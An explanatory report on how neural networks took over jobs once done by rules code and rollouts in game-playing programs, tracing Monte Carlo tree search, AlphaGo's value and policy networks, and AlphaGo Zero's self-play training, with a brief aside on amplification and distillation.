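# How game rules and simulated playouts were replaced by learned networks, from AlphaGo to MuZero

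## The jobs a simulator does in a game-playing program

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero are programs that play board games such as Go and chess, and MuZero also plays Atari video games. DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google, published them between 2016 and 2020. All four choose moves by looking ahead and use neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that a training procedure sets from examples. With each program in the series, networks took over more of the work that hand-written code had done in earlier programs. In this report, a job is "absorbed" when trained weights do it instead of external code, and the program no longer needs the code for that job.

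The exact simulator is the code that applies the true rules of the game. It lists the legal moves in any position, produces the position that follows any legal move, and computes the result when the game ends. A game-playing program uses the simulator for several jobs, and a network can take over one of them while the simulator continues to do the rest. The statement that a program "does not need the rules" is therefore unclear unless we know which job it refers to. The jobs are easiest to see in the search method that Go programs used before neural networks.

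### Positions, policies and values

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. A connected block of stones is removed when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, can never be captured, and many fights are over whether a group can make its second eye. A player may not repeat an earlier board, so a position consists of the stones, the player to move and some of the history. The game ends when both players pass, and the player with the larger territory wins.

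Moves connect positions into a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each finished game is a leaf. A policy gives every legal move in a position a probability of being chosen. The value of a move under a policy is the average result when both sides then follow that policy until the game ends. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, write this as Q^π(s,a) = E_π[z | s,a], where s is the position, a the move, π the policy and z the final result. The optimal value of a move is the result when both sides play perfectly afterwards. In a game without dice or hidden cards, it is a definite win, loss or draw.

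In principle a program could compute optimal values by working backwards from the leaves of the game tree, but the trees for chess and Go are too large to search completely. With b legal moves per position and d moves per game, a tree holds roughly b^d sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80 for chess, which makes about 10^123 sequences, and b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150 for Go, which makes about 10^360.

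Chess programs got round this by stopping after some number of moves and scoring the unfinished position with a formula based on such things as the pieces left on the board. Go programmers tried for decades to find a comparable formula and failed. According to Gelly and Silver, material and mobility, which chess formulas rely on, are nearly worthless in Go. The size of Go was only part of the problem, because programs also lacked a way to judge an unfinished game. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) points out that Go on a 9×9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of possible moves per turn, yet chess methods still could not beat experienced humans at it.

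Researchers usually report playing strength as an Elo rating. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A 200-point lead therefore gives an expected score of about 75 percent, and a 500-point lead about 95 percent. Because the formula uses only the difference between ratings, each scale needs an anchor, and ratings from tournaments with different anchors can't be compared directly. The server on which Go programs played each other anchored its scale by assigning 1800 to GnuGo, an open-source program.

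### One pass of Monte Carlo tree search

A rollout lets a program judge a position without a formula. The program plays quickly from that position to the end of the game, choosing moves for both sides with a fast policy, and records who won. The average result over many rollouts is its estimate of the position. Tesauro and Galperin (2025), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, which dates from 1996, ran rollouts for each available action, using an existing policy for every later decision, and then took the action with the best average. The technique did very well in backgammon but began badly in Go. Bernd Brügmann's Go program Gobble judged moves by random games and played at around 25 kyu, a beginner's rank. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) identifies a search tree as the crucial component Gobble lacked.

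A 2006 paper by Coulom described the method now known as Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). In the same year, *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, by Kocsis and Szepesvári, introduced UCT, which became its standard selection rule. The search grows a tree through many passes from the root. Each pass has four phases, which Veness, Lanctot and Bowling call selection, expansion, rollout and backup in *Variance Reduction in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*.

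Suppose Black is choosing between moves A and B. After 14 search passes, A has led to 6 Black wins in 10 tries and B to 2 in 4.

*Selection.* The program scores each move by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the move's average so far: Q + c·√(ln N / n). Q is the average, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the move has been tried, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. With c = 1, move A scores 0.60 + 0.51 = 1.11 and move B scores 0.50 + 0.81 = 1.31. The program chooses B, which has a lower average but has been tried fewer times. On White's turn it subtracts the bonus and chooses the move with the lowest score. It repeats this down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain.

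*Expansion.* It adds that position to the tree, with all counts at zero.

*Rollout.* It plays the game from there to the end with the cheap policy. Say Black wins.

In the *backup* step, the program adds one visit to every position on the path and moves every average on the path towards the new result. Move B now has 3 wins in 5 visits.

When time runs out, the program plays the root move with the best average or, in many programs, the most visits. Coulom's original used the same loop, but it chose moves according to their estimated probability of being better than the current best move, and it passed a blend of the average and the maximum up the tree.

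One pass of this loop is called a simulation. It goes down the tree once and ends by evaluating one new position. A simulation may use the simulator, which is the code that applies the rules, hundreds of times. In 2006 the evaluation was always a rollout, so Gelly and Silver use "simulation" for the whole simulated game. Later programs also count simulations, although they evaluate the new position without playing it out.

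### Two errors in a rollout

An average of rollouts can be wrong because the sample is small. This sampling error shrinks as the program runs more rollouts, which takes more computing time. If Black wins half of all rollouts from a position, each result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average of 100 rollouts has a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The standard error falls to 2.5 points with 400 rollouts and to half a point with 10,000.

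Suppose White's largest group is under attack and White has 20 legal replies. One makes the group's second eye, which saves it and wins the game. After any of the other 19, Black captures the group and wins. A uniformly random policy picks the saving move once in 20 tries on average, so the rollouts put White's chances at about 5 percent, even though White always wins with correct play. Increasing the number of rollouts from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error from about 2 percentage points to about 0.2, but the estimate stays near 5 percent. The gap between the average result under the rollout policy and the result of perfect play is called bias. Veness and colleagues describe its effect as "mistakes which cannot be corrected through additional sampling".

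The example assumes that Black punishes every wrong reply, but a random Black would often fail to. In *Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go*, Fernando and Müller (2013) show a real case in which the same point is the only move that does not lose for either side. The rollouts of the Go program Fuego repeatedly missed it for both colours, so whether the group lived depended on chance. The rollout average would then fall between a win and a loss, even though correct play decides the position outright.

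They also measured how often rollout policies blunder, using nearly 57,000 positions from 9×9 games between programs. They counted a move as a blunder if a deeper Fuego search showed that it turned a win into a loss and lost at least five points. An almost purely random policy blundered on 9.95 percent of moves and Fuego's tuned policy on 4.14 percent. At the tuned policy's rate, a 40-move rollout contains one or two blunders on average. Such rollouts are useful only because the two sides' mistakes can cancel out.

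Because the estimates depend on errors cancelling, a stronger rollout policy can make them worse. In *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, Silver and Tesauro (2009) trained several rollout policies for very small boards and rated each one both as a player on its own and as the source of rollouts for a simple search. On the 5×5 board, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards winning) produced a policy rated 816 after 20,000 training games and 947 after 100,000, but the rating of the search that used it fell from 1234 to 1159. A policy that they trained so that its errors would cancel reached only 719 on its own but 1367 inside the search. The boards were tiny and the policies simple, but the result shows that making the rollout player as strong as possible can't be relied on to improve the estimates.

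The tree reduces bias in a different way. Once the position with the 20 replies is in the tree, the search tries each reply, finds that one of them wins, and sends most later passes there, so the average rises from 5 percent towards 100. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that with UCT the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root goes to zero as the number of passes grows. In their tests on artificial game trees, UCT converged on the correct move, while plain rollouts with uniformly random moves levelled off at a substantial failure rate.

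The guarantee has little practical value on a full Go board. In those tests UCT needed on the order of b^(d/2) passes to converge, and if the same held for Go, it would need around 10^180. In practice, most of each game lies beyond the edge of the tree, where the rollout policy alone determines the estimate. Coulom's program Crazy Stone won the 9×9 gold medal at the 11th Computer Olympiad, but it won only 32 percent of its games against GNU Go with eight minutes per game, and 36 percent with sixteen. Most of its losses came from long forced sequences that GNU Go found easily.

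### Three jobs for one piece of code

The simulator has a part in almost every step of this process, and in one more that classical MCTS does not include. Its work divides into three jobs:

1. playing positions out to the end in order to judge them;
2. supplying the legal moves, the next positions and the endings inside the search;
3. refereeing the games from which a network learns.

Gelly and Silver's pseudocode for UCT separates the first two jobs. One procedure descends the tree and another plays the rollout, but both use the same board object, which has functions that list the legal moves, play a move, report whether the game is over and report whether Black has won. In a 150-move game, a simulation that goes ten moves deep in the tree applies the rules about ten times there and about 140 times in the rollout. Pachi, one of the strongest Go programs before AlphaGo, ran 100,000 simulations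 per move, which by the same estimate means about 14 million rule applications per move in rollouts.

Playing out is the only one of the three jobs that the rules don't fully define. The rules fix which moves are legal and what each leads to, but a rollout also needs a policy to choose a move at every turn. In the pseudocode, the rollout procedure gets each move from a default policy and then plays it on the board. The result depends on both the position and the policy, which is why the value Q^π has the policy as a superscript. An exact simulator can therefore produce very inaccurate judgements, as in the example of the 20 replies, where the code applied every rule correctly and the bias came entirely from the policy. A network that takes over this job, as AlphaGo's value network did in part, has to predict how games turn out under some way of playing, but it doesn't have to reproduce any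 of the rules.

During lookahead, the selection rule chooses the moves inside the tree, and the simulator only has to compute their consequences correctly. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), the MuZero paper, lists three ways AlphaZero's search used the rules: to get from one position to the next, to determine which moves were available at each node, and to recognize finished games, whose true result then replaced the network's estimate. All three remain when rollouts are removed. Unlike a biased rollout, a mistake in the rules can make the search explore positions that cannot occur. If the code allowed a forbidden recapture, the search would build a whole branch from that illegal move, and the error would affect every average above it.

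Outside the search, the simulator referees the games that a program plays for training. It keeps both sides to legal moves and computes the final result, which the network learns to predict. Gelly and Silver describe a Go program from before AlphaGo, RLGO, that learned weights for about a million small stone patterns from games against itself, with a reward of 1 when Black won and 0 when White did. The simulator is used far less often for refereeing than for search. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move of a training game, so it applied the rules hundreds of times in the search for every time it applied them on the actual board. But refereeing is self-play training's only source of information about the real game. A faulty scoring function would teach the network to win a different game, and more self-play with the same simulator would not reveal the error. MuZero replaced the rules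 inside the search with a learned model, but it still played its training games in the real environment, which also supplied the list of legal moves at the root of each search.

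## Replacing rollouts with a value network

A value network estimates the result of a game from a given position, so a program can judge the position without playing it out. AlphaGo averaged the network's estimates with those from rollouts. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none, the first win by a program over a professional on the full board without a handicap. Backgammon programs had combined the two methods twenty years earlier, but they started with the network and added rollouts later to improve on it.

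### Backgammon added rollouts to a network

In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their checkers around a board. There are 21 possible dice combinations and about 20 legal moves for each, so every turn multiplies the number of positions to search by several hundred, which makes deep search impractical. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that estimates the expected outcome of a position. In its basic form, the program scores every position it could move to and picks the best.

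*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how the network was trained. It started with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. After every move, training moved the estimate for the previous position towards the estimate for the new one. In its simplest form, the change in the weights is Δw = α·(Y′ − Y)·∇Y, where Y is the old estimate, Y′ the new one, ∇Y the direction in weight space that raises the old estimate fastest, and α a small step size. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced Y′. Results therefore corrected the estimates for final positions first, and over many games the corrections spread back to earlier positions.

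A backgammon network whose only input was the number of checkers at each location reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. With hand-made inputs that encoded expert concepts, TD-Gammon became stronger than every earlier backgammon program. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. Its estimates of a position's value were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although competing plays commonly differ by only a hundredth. It still chose good moves because the positions it compared were so similar that the errors were nearly equal and cancelled out.

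Galperin (1994) presented rollouts as an addition to a learned backgammon evaluation, and Tesauro and Galperin then measured the gain. They graded players by the points lost per decision on about 800 test positions. TD-Gammon without lookahead lost 0.0120. Its network was too slow to play games to the end in the time available for a move, so they stopped each rollout after seven steps and used the network's estimate of the resulting position instead of a final result. These truncated rollouts reduced the loss to 0.0018 at 65 seconds per move on a 32-node supercomputer, or to 0.0027 at 18 seconds. They estimated that the best humans would lose 0.005 to 0.006. The grades came from TD-Gammon's own rollouts, which may have biased the results in its favor, but a smaller network also improved, from 0.0152 to 0.0032.

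Truncating a rollout reduces sampling error, because fewer dice rolls affect the score, but it adds the network's bias to the result. Truncated rollouts in GNU Backgammon, a free program, are therefore better for comparing two moves than for estimating the chance of winning, because much of the network's error is common to both moves. Experts came to trust TD-Gammon's rollouts more than their own judgement. After a rollout scored a standard opening play below its alternative, that play virtually disappeared from tournaments.

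A program can acquire a value network and rollouts in either order. Backgammon programmers already had a good network when they used rollouts to correct it, whereas Go programmers used rollouts before they had a good network.

Tesauro expected Go to be harder than backgammon because it has no dice. Dice lead self-play into varied positions and make the value change smoothly from one position to the next. Without them, a small change on the board can turn a won position into a lost one. Tesauro thought that self-play in such games would need an outside source of noise, such as random starting positions or moves drawn from a probability distribution. AlphaGo's training used the second method.

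### Training AlphaGo's networks

Silver and colleagues began with human games. Their main data set held 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. They trained a 13-layer policy network to predict the human's next move, and the best version was right in 57.0 percent of test positions, compared with 44.4 percent for the best result from other research groups. For the rollouts they trained a much simpler policy on small patterns of stones. It predicted only 24.2 percent of human moves but was 1,500 times faster, choosing a move in 2 microseconds where the policy network took 3 milliseconds.

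Self-play then improved the policy network. A copy of the network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves it had played more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. The update is Δρ ∝ z·∂log p(a|s)/∂ρ, where ρ is the network's weights, p(a|s) is the probability it gave to the move a that it played in position s, and z is the result, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. After a day of training and about 1.3 million games, the improved policy won more than 80 percent of its games against the version trained only on human moves.

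The value network learned from games that the improved policy played against itself. Training reduced the squared difference between the network's estimate v and the result z:

Δθ ∝ (z − v(s))·∂v(s)/∂θ

The value network is trained to minimize the squared error between its predictions and game results. One game result is weak evidence of a position's value, but over many results, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the player to move wins 60 of 100 games from similar positions, the best estimate is (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2. Rollouts from those positions with the same policy would also average about 0.2. Training on game results therefore teaches the network to estimate the average rollout result without running any rollouts.

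### Memorized games and the cure

Silver and colleagues first trained the value network on positions from the human games, each labelled with the result of its game. The network overfitted, memorizing results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on games held back for testing. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, and the 29.4 million positions came from only 160,000 games. The network could therefore predict a position's label by recognizing the game.

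For the second attempt they generated 30 million new games and kept one position from each. The procedure for a single game was:

1. Choose a move number U at random between 1 and 450.
2. Let the policy trained on human moves play up to move U − 1.
3. Play one legal move completely at random.
4. Record the position, and let the improved policy play both sides to the end.
5. Store the recorded position with the final result.

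The random move and the varied play before it added noise, much as dice do in backgammon. The improved policy made every move after the recorded position, so the game's result was an unbiased sample of that position's value under the policy.

The error was now 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set. The number of positions had hardly changed, but the number of independent results had risen nearly 190-fold. The gap between training and test error fell from 0.18 to 0.008. This is better evidence of improvement than the drop in test error from 0.37 to 0.234, because those two test errors come from different kinds of games.

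Preventing overfitting took more than twenty times as many games as the policy's self-play training, and almost every position in them was discarded. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) states that more than 100,000 independent samples are needed to avoid overfitting. That was too many games to play with a search before each move, so the paper's value network learned from games that the policy network played without search. The threshold can't be universal, since AlphaGo's value network overfitted on 160,000 human games.

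The overfitting could also be reduced without fresh games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues went back to the human games from KGS and trained a deeper network to predict both the move and the result. They gave the error on the result a hundredth of the weight of the error on the move. The value error was 0.177 in training and 0.185 in test. Several things changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

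### What the value network took over

Silver and colleagues tested the finished value network on positions from human expert games, comparing one evaluation by the network with the average of 100 rollouts. The network was consistently more accurate than rollouts with the fast policy. It came close to the accuracy of rollouts with the improved policy network while using 1/15,000 of the computation. The ratio is roughly what one would expect, since 100 rollouts of 150 moves each require 15,000 network evaluations and the value network requires one. Most of the computation moved to training, which took a week on 50 GPUs (processors well suited to neural networks), in addition to generating the self-play games.

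The simulator was still needed to apply the rules and score those 30 million games. The network also learned the bias of the policy that played them and added its own errors.

Training also built one rule of the game into the weights of AlphaGo's value network. White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second, and the network learned to judge positions for a komi of 7.5. A program that relies on rollouts can switch to a different komi by changing one number in its scoring code, but AlphaGo's value network would have needed retraining. When Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo in handicap games, they used a non-standard handicap system that kept komi at 7.5.

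Hand-written code also prepared the networks' input. It encoded each position as 48 planes, which are 19×19 grids of numbers, and added one more for the value network to show the colour to play. Only three planes showed where the stones were. Others showed how recently each stone had been played, how many empty points adjoined each chain of stones, and how many stones a move would capture or expose to capture. The code needed the rules to calculate these because it had to work out the effect of each move.

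Two of AlphaGo's input planes marked moves that would capture or escape in a ladder, which its code found with a small search. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a chain of stones while the other keeps extending it, forming a zigzag that can cross the whole board. A stone at the far end may decide whether the chain is captured.

Silver and colleagues tested a version of the policy network with only the first 20 input planes, which left out captures and ladders. It predicted 54.7 percent of human moves, compared with 55.4 percent for the network with all the planes. In AlphaGo's search, it won 40 percent of games against the full version. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ladder planes or test the value network's inputs. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, took as input only the stones, their recent history and the colour to play, and it learned ladders surprisingly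 late in training.

### Mixing the two evaluations

AlphaGo's search still adds a bonus to each move's average, but the bonus now depends partly on the policy network. It is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability that the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore tries moves with a high P early on.

The probabilities came from the policy trained on human moves, which worked better in the search than the stronger self-play version. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans consider a wider range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, still calls the result surprising and in need of more work. The value network, however, gave better results when trained on games played by the stronger policy.

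When a pass reaches a leaf, AlphaGo evaluates the position s there as

V(s) = (1 − λ)·v(s) + λ·z

where v(s) is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one rollout with the fast policy, and λ sets the weight of the rollout. Both v and z run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Suppose λ = 0.5, the network gives v = 0.2, and the rollout ends in a loss, so z = −1. Then V = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The network alone put the chance of winning at 60 percent, and the mixture puts it at 30.

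One rollout can therefore change a single evaluation a lot, but the search averages over many rollouts. If 7 of 10 rollouts below a move end in wins, their average is 0.4. If the network's estimates average 0.2, the mixed value of the move is 0.3. AlphaGo stores the two averages separately because rollouts run on CPUs and the networks run on GPUs, so their results arrive at different times.

Setting λ to 0 switches off the rollouts, and setting it to 1 switches off the value network. Either way, the search still needs the exact simulator inside the tree.

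### The component tournament

Silver and colleagues built seven variants of AlphaGo and had them play each other and several other Go programs. Each variant had five seconds per move on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. A simpler pattern-based policy supplied the move probabilities in searches without the policy network.

| Components | λ | GPUs for policy network | GPUs for value network | Elo |
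|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 2890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 1 | 8 | 0 | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 2077 |
| Value network | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1655 |
| Policy network without search | – | 0 | 0 | 1517 |
| Rollouts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1457 |

Crazy Stone, the strongest of the other programs, had a rating of 1929 on the same scale. AlphaGo was therefore stronger than any earlier program even with its rollouts switched off, so a value network could replace rollouts in Go. But AlphaGo was weaker when it combined the policy network with only the value network than with only rollouts, and it was far stronger with all three. Adding the value network to the policy network and rollouts gained 474 points, while adding rollouts to the two networks gained 713.

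The direct games give a more detailed picture. The last column shows the 95 percent confidence interval for the first program's win rate.

| First program | Second program | First program's wins | Interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| All components | Policy and rollouts | 95% | 93–96% |
| All components | Policy and value | 99% | 95–100% |
| All components | Value and rollouts | 100% | 96–100% |
| Policy and rollouts | Policy and value | 61% | 52–69% |
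| Policy and rollouts | Value and rollouts | 87% | 77–93% |
| Policy and value | Value and rollouts | 65% | 52–75% |
| Value and rollouts | Rollouts | 100% | 82–100% |
| Value and rollouts | Value | 71% | 36–92% |
| Value | Rollouts | 78% | 45–94% |

The advantage of rollouts over the value network was smaller in direct play than in the ratings. A 239-point lead implies a win rate of about 80 percent, but the variant with rollouts won 61 percent, equivalent to a lead of about 78 points. The ratings also include games against other programs, where the difference was larger. Against Crazy Stone, the policy network won 98 percent of games with rollouts and 74 percent with the value network.

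Without the policy network, the order reversed: the value network was rated 1655 and rollouts 1457. The two versions played too few games against each other to confirm this, and the interval for the win rate runs from 45 to 94 percent. But the value network also did better against Crazy Stone, winning 36 percent of its games, while rollouts won 5 percent.

The hardware differed between variants too. The policy network had eight GPUs to itself when paired with rollouts, but only two when paired with the value network. Some of the 239 points may come from those extra GPUs. In a separate test, the complete program's rating rose from 2738 with two GPUs to 2890 with eight, but that program divided its GPUs between two networks, so its gain can't be used to correct for the hardware difference here. Meanwhile, the variants without rollouts made little use of the CPUs that would have run them. The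 tournament shows which program was strongest on this machine, but not which evaluation would win with everything else equal.

Rollouts did well in the search even though the value network had beaten them on accuracy, so accuracy on isolated positions was evidently a poor guide to the strength of the whole program. The accuracy test used 100 rollouts per position, whereas the search could run many more. AlphaGo's fast policy could complete about 1,000 rollouts per second on each processor thread, so 40 threads could run on the order of 200,000 in five seconds. The search also spread them over many positions in the tree, which corrects some of their bias.

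### Why the mixture worked, and how rollouts lost ground

Silver and colleagues think the value network and rollouts complement each other. The value network approximates the outcome of games played by a strong policy that is too slow for rollouts. A rollout uses a weaker policy but plays to the end of the game and scores the final position exactly. The network can misjudge an unusual position that a rollout would resolve, but it can also correctly judge a fight in which the rollout policy would blunder.

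Averaging helps more when such errors are less correlated. If two unbiased estimates have the same mean squared error E, and their errors have correlation c, an even mixture of the two has mean squared error E·(1 + c)/2. The error is halved if c = 0 and unchanged if c = 1. The tournament results are consistent with this explanation, but the tournament didn't measure the correlation.

Later tuning gives the explanation more support. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, describe an automatic procedure that proposed settings, tried each one in 50 games against a fixed version of the program, and used the results to choose the next. They let the mixing ratio r change with the move number m:

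r(m) = σ(σ⁻¹(r₀) + a·m)

Here r₀ is the ratio at the start of the game, a sets how fast it changes, and σ is the logistic function, which keeps r between 0 and 1. The best setting gave the value network more weight early in the game and less towards the end. Good settings gave a nearly even mixture around move 150. According to Chen and colleagues, the network was better at judging the whole board in the opening, and rollouts became accurate in the endgame, when few moves remained.

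As the program developed, repeated tuning gave the value network more and more weight relative to rollouts, and Chen and colleagues write that this eventually led the team to abandon rollouts. By March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one, its value network was learning from fast games that the complete program played with search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that AlphaGo Master, which won 60 online games against top professionals in January 2017, still used rollouts and the hand-made inputs, while AlphaGo Zero used neither.

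## Training the network on the results of its own search

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, uses no rollouts. Its search evaluates each new position with one call to a neural network. The program learned without any human games, because its own search produced the training examples. The network learned to predict which moves the search would prefer and which side would win. As the network improved, the search became stronger and produced better training examples.

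### From search to training data

A single network takes in the position and gives two outputs. One is p, a probability for every move, and the other is v, an estimate of the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its weights are random at the start. Silver and colleagues then repeat the following steps:

1. *Search.* From the current position, the program runs 1,600 simulations. At each node it takes the move with the highest Q + c·P·√(ΣN)/(1 + N), where Q is the move's average so far, P its probability from the network, N its visits, ΣN the visits to all moves at that node, and c a constant. At the first position outside the tree, the network supplies v, which updates the averages along the path, and p, which becomes the set of P values for the new node.
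2. *Turn visits into probabilities.* Each move a gets π_a = N_a^(1/τ) / Σ_b N_b^(1/τ). The number τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly π favours the most visited move.
3. *Play.* For the first 30 moves of the game, τ is 1 and the program draws its move at random from π. After that it plays the most visited move.
4. *Score.* When the game ends, the exact simulator decides the winner. The program stores every position with its π and with z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
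5. *Train.* The network learns from positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games, and the new weights go into the next searches.

A search guided by the network might never try a good move to which the network gives a low probability. The program therefore mixes random noise into the move probabilities at the root of the search, with the noise making up a quarter of the mix, and relies on the search to reject any bad moves the noise introduces. To guard against bad weights, Silver and colleagues tested the new network after every 1,000 training steps in 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced the best one only if the new network won more than 55 percent.

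### One training update

Training reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. The second, the cross-entropy, is smallest when p equals π. The third penalizes large weights θ to discourage overfitting, and its constant c is different from the c used in the search.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and estimates v = 0.2. The search then visits them 800, 600 and 200 times. With τ = 1, π is 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, so the most probable move is now A instead of B. The player to move goes on to win, so z = 1.

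The value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The policy term, with natural logarithms, is

−(0.5·log 0.3 + 0.375·log 0.5 + 0.125·log 0.2) = 0.602 + 0.260 + 0.201 = 1.063

The policy term could fall no lower than 0.974, its value when p matches π exactly. The network computes p by exponentiating a raw score for each move and dividing by the total. The slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is therefore p − π, which is −0.2 for A, +0.125 for B and +0.075 for C. Training moves the scores the opposite way. Changing them by the full slope would make the probabilities about 0.37, 0.44 and 0.19, and the policy term would fall to 1.013. The slope with respect to v is 2(v − z) = −1.6, so v rises. A real update changes the network's weights by a much smaller step, averaged over 2,048 positions.

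If the player had lost, v would have moved down, but p would have changed in the same way. AlphaGo's self-play training had raised the probability of every move in a won game, including the blunders, and lowered the probability of every move in a lost one. AlphaGo Zero's search produces separate target move probabilities for each position, so the policy no longer has to learn from one result per game.

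The first full run took about three days and produced 4.9 million games, at roughly 0.4 seconds per move. Training used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 290 samples per game. AlphaGo's value network had trained on only one position per game to avoid memorizing results. In this run, new games kept arriving and the same weights also had to predict moves, which probably prevented much memorization.

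After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. It ran on one machine with 4 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within the first 24 hours.

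### Policy iteration and Expert Iteration

Policy iteration is a classic method that alternates between policy evaluation, which estimates how good each position is under the current policy, and policy improvement, which uses those estimates to choose better moves. In AlphaGo Zero, search improves the policy, since the search probabilities π usually select much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities p. Self-play evaluates the policy, since each game result z is a sample of how a position turns out when both sides play with search. Training then fits the network to both π and z. The fit is only approximate, which is why Silver and colleagues call the method approximate policy iteration.

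Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber of University College London developed the same idea independently and published it in May 2017 as Expert Iteration. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, the search is the "expert" and the network is the "apprentice" that learns to imitate it. The trained network then guides the next round of search. An earlier Atari project had also trained a network to imitate a tree search, but it never used the network to guide the search.

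They tested the method on 9×9 Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. One experiment trained one network on the move that the search chose and another on the full distribution of visits, as in AlphaGo Zero. In the example above, the first network's target would be 1, 0, 0, so it would learn nothing about B being nearly as good as A. The two networks predicted the search's chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0 and 47.7 percent, but the one trained on visits was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger.

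After training on three further batches of 100,000 positions, the apprentice network played about as well as the search it had imitated. Without any lookahead, it won 87 of 162 games against the search running 10,000 simulations per move. When the network guided that search, the combination won 97 percent of games against the original. The network halved the search's speed, but this mattered much less than its guidance, since doubling the original search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56 percent.

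The Hex program trained its network on search results but still averaged the value network's estimates with rollouts. AlphaGo Zero's two changes, training on search results and dropping rollouts, could therefore have been made separately.

### Amplification and distillation

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw AlphaGo Zero as an example of a more general procedure. *Amplification* calls a weak policy many times to make a better decision than a single call would. *Distillation* then trains a network to produce that better decision in one call. In AlphaGo Zero, the search amplifies the network's move probabilities p and value estimate v, and training distills the result back into the network. Christiano hoped to train other AI systems the same way. A question-answering system, for instance, could be amplified by breaking hard questions into easier ones. The plan requires an amplification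 step that makes the system more capable without changing what it is trying to do.

AlphaGo Zero offers little evidence on that last requirement. In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, AlexMennen (2018) objects that because people measure a Go program's success on a single scale, they often don't distinguish its capability from its alignment with what its designers want.

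Christiano's description also mistakenly included "a rollout to see who wins" in the amplification step, as fig points out in *fig's shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. AlphaGo's search used such rollouts, but AlphaGo Zero's does not. AlphaGo Zero plays games to the end only to generate training data, and this still requires the exact simulator. Each of those games resembles one extremely slow rollout, with 1,600 simulations behind every move, and v learns to predict the average result.

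### What made rollouts dispensable

Better networks are the most likely explanation. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games and put each into AlphaGo Zero's search, which had no rollouts. Two used residual layers, where each block adds its output to its input. This makes very deep networks easier to train. The other two used the plainer convolutional design of AlphaGo Lee. In each pair, one version had separate policy and value networks, and the other combined them into one network with two outputs.

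Residual layers added over 600 Elo points, and combining the move-prediction and result-prediction networks into one added about another 600. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting results. It also needed less computation, although Silver and colleagues think the larger benefit came from forcing the network to use one set of internal features for both predictions.

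In AlphaGo's component tournament, adding rollouts to the two networks had raised the program's rating by 713 points. The ratings come from different groups of players, so we can't compare the two gains exactly, but better networks evidently improved play at least about as much as rollouts had. The experiment doesn't show whether rollouts would have made the best of the four networks even stronger.

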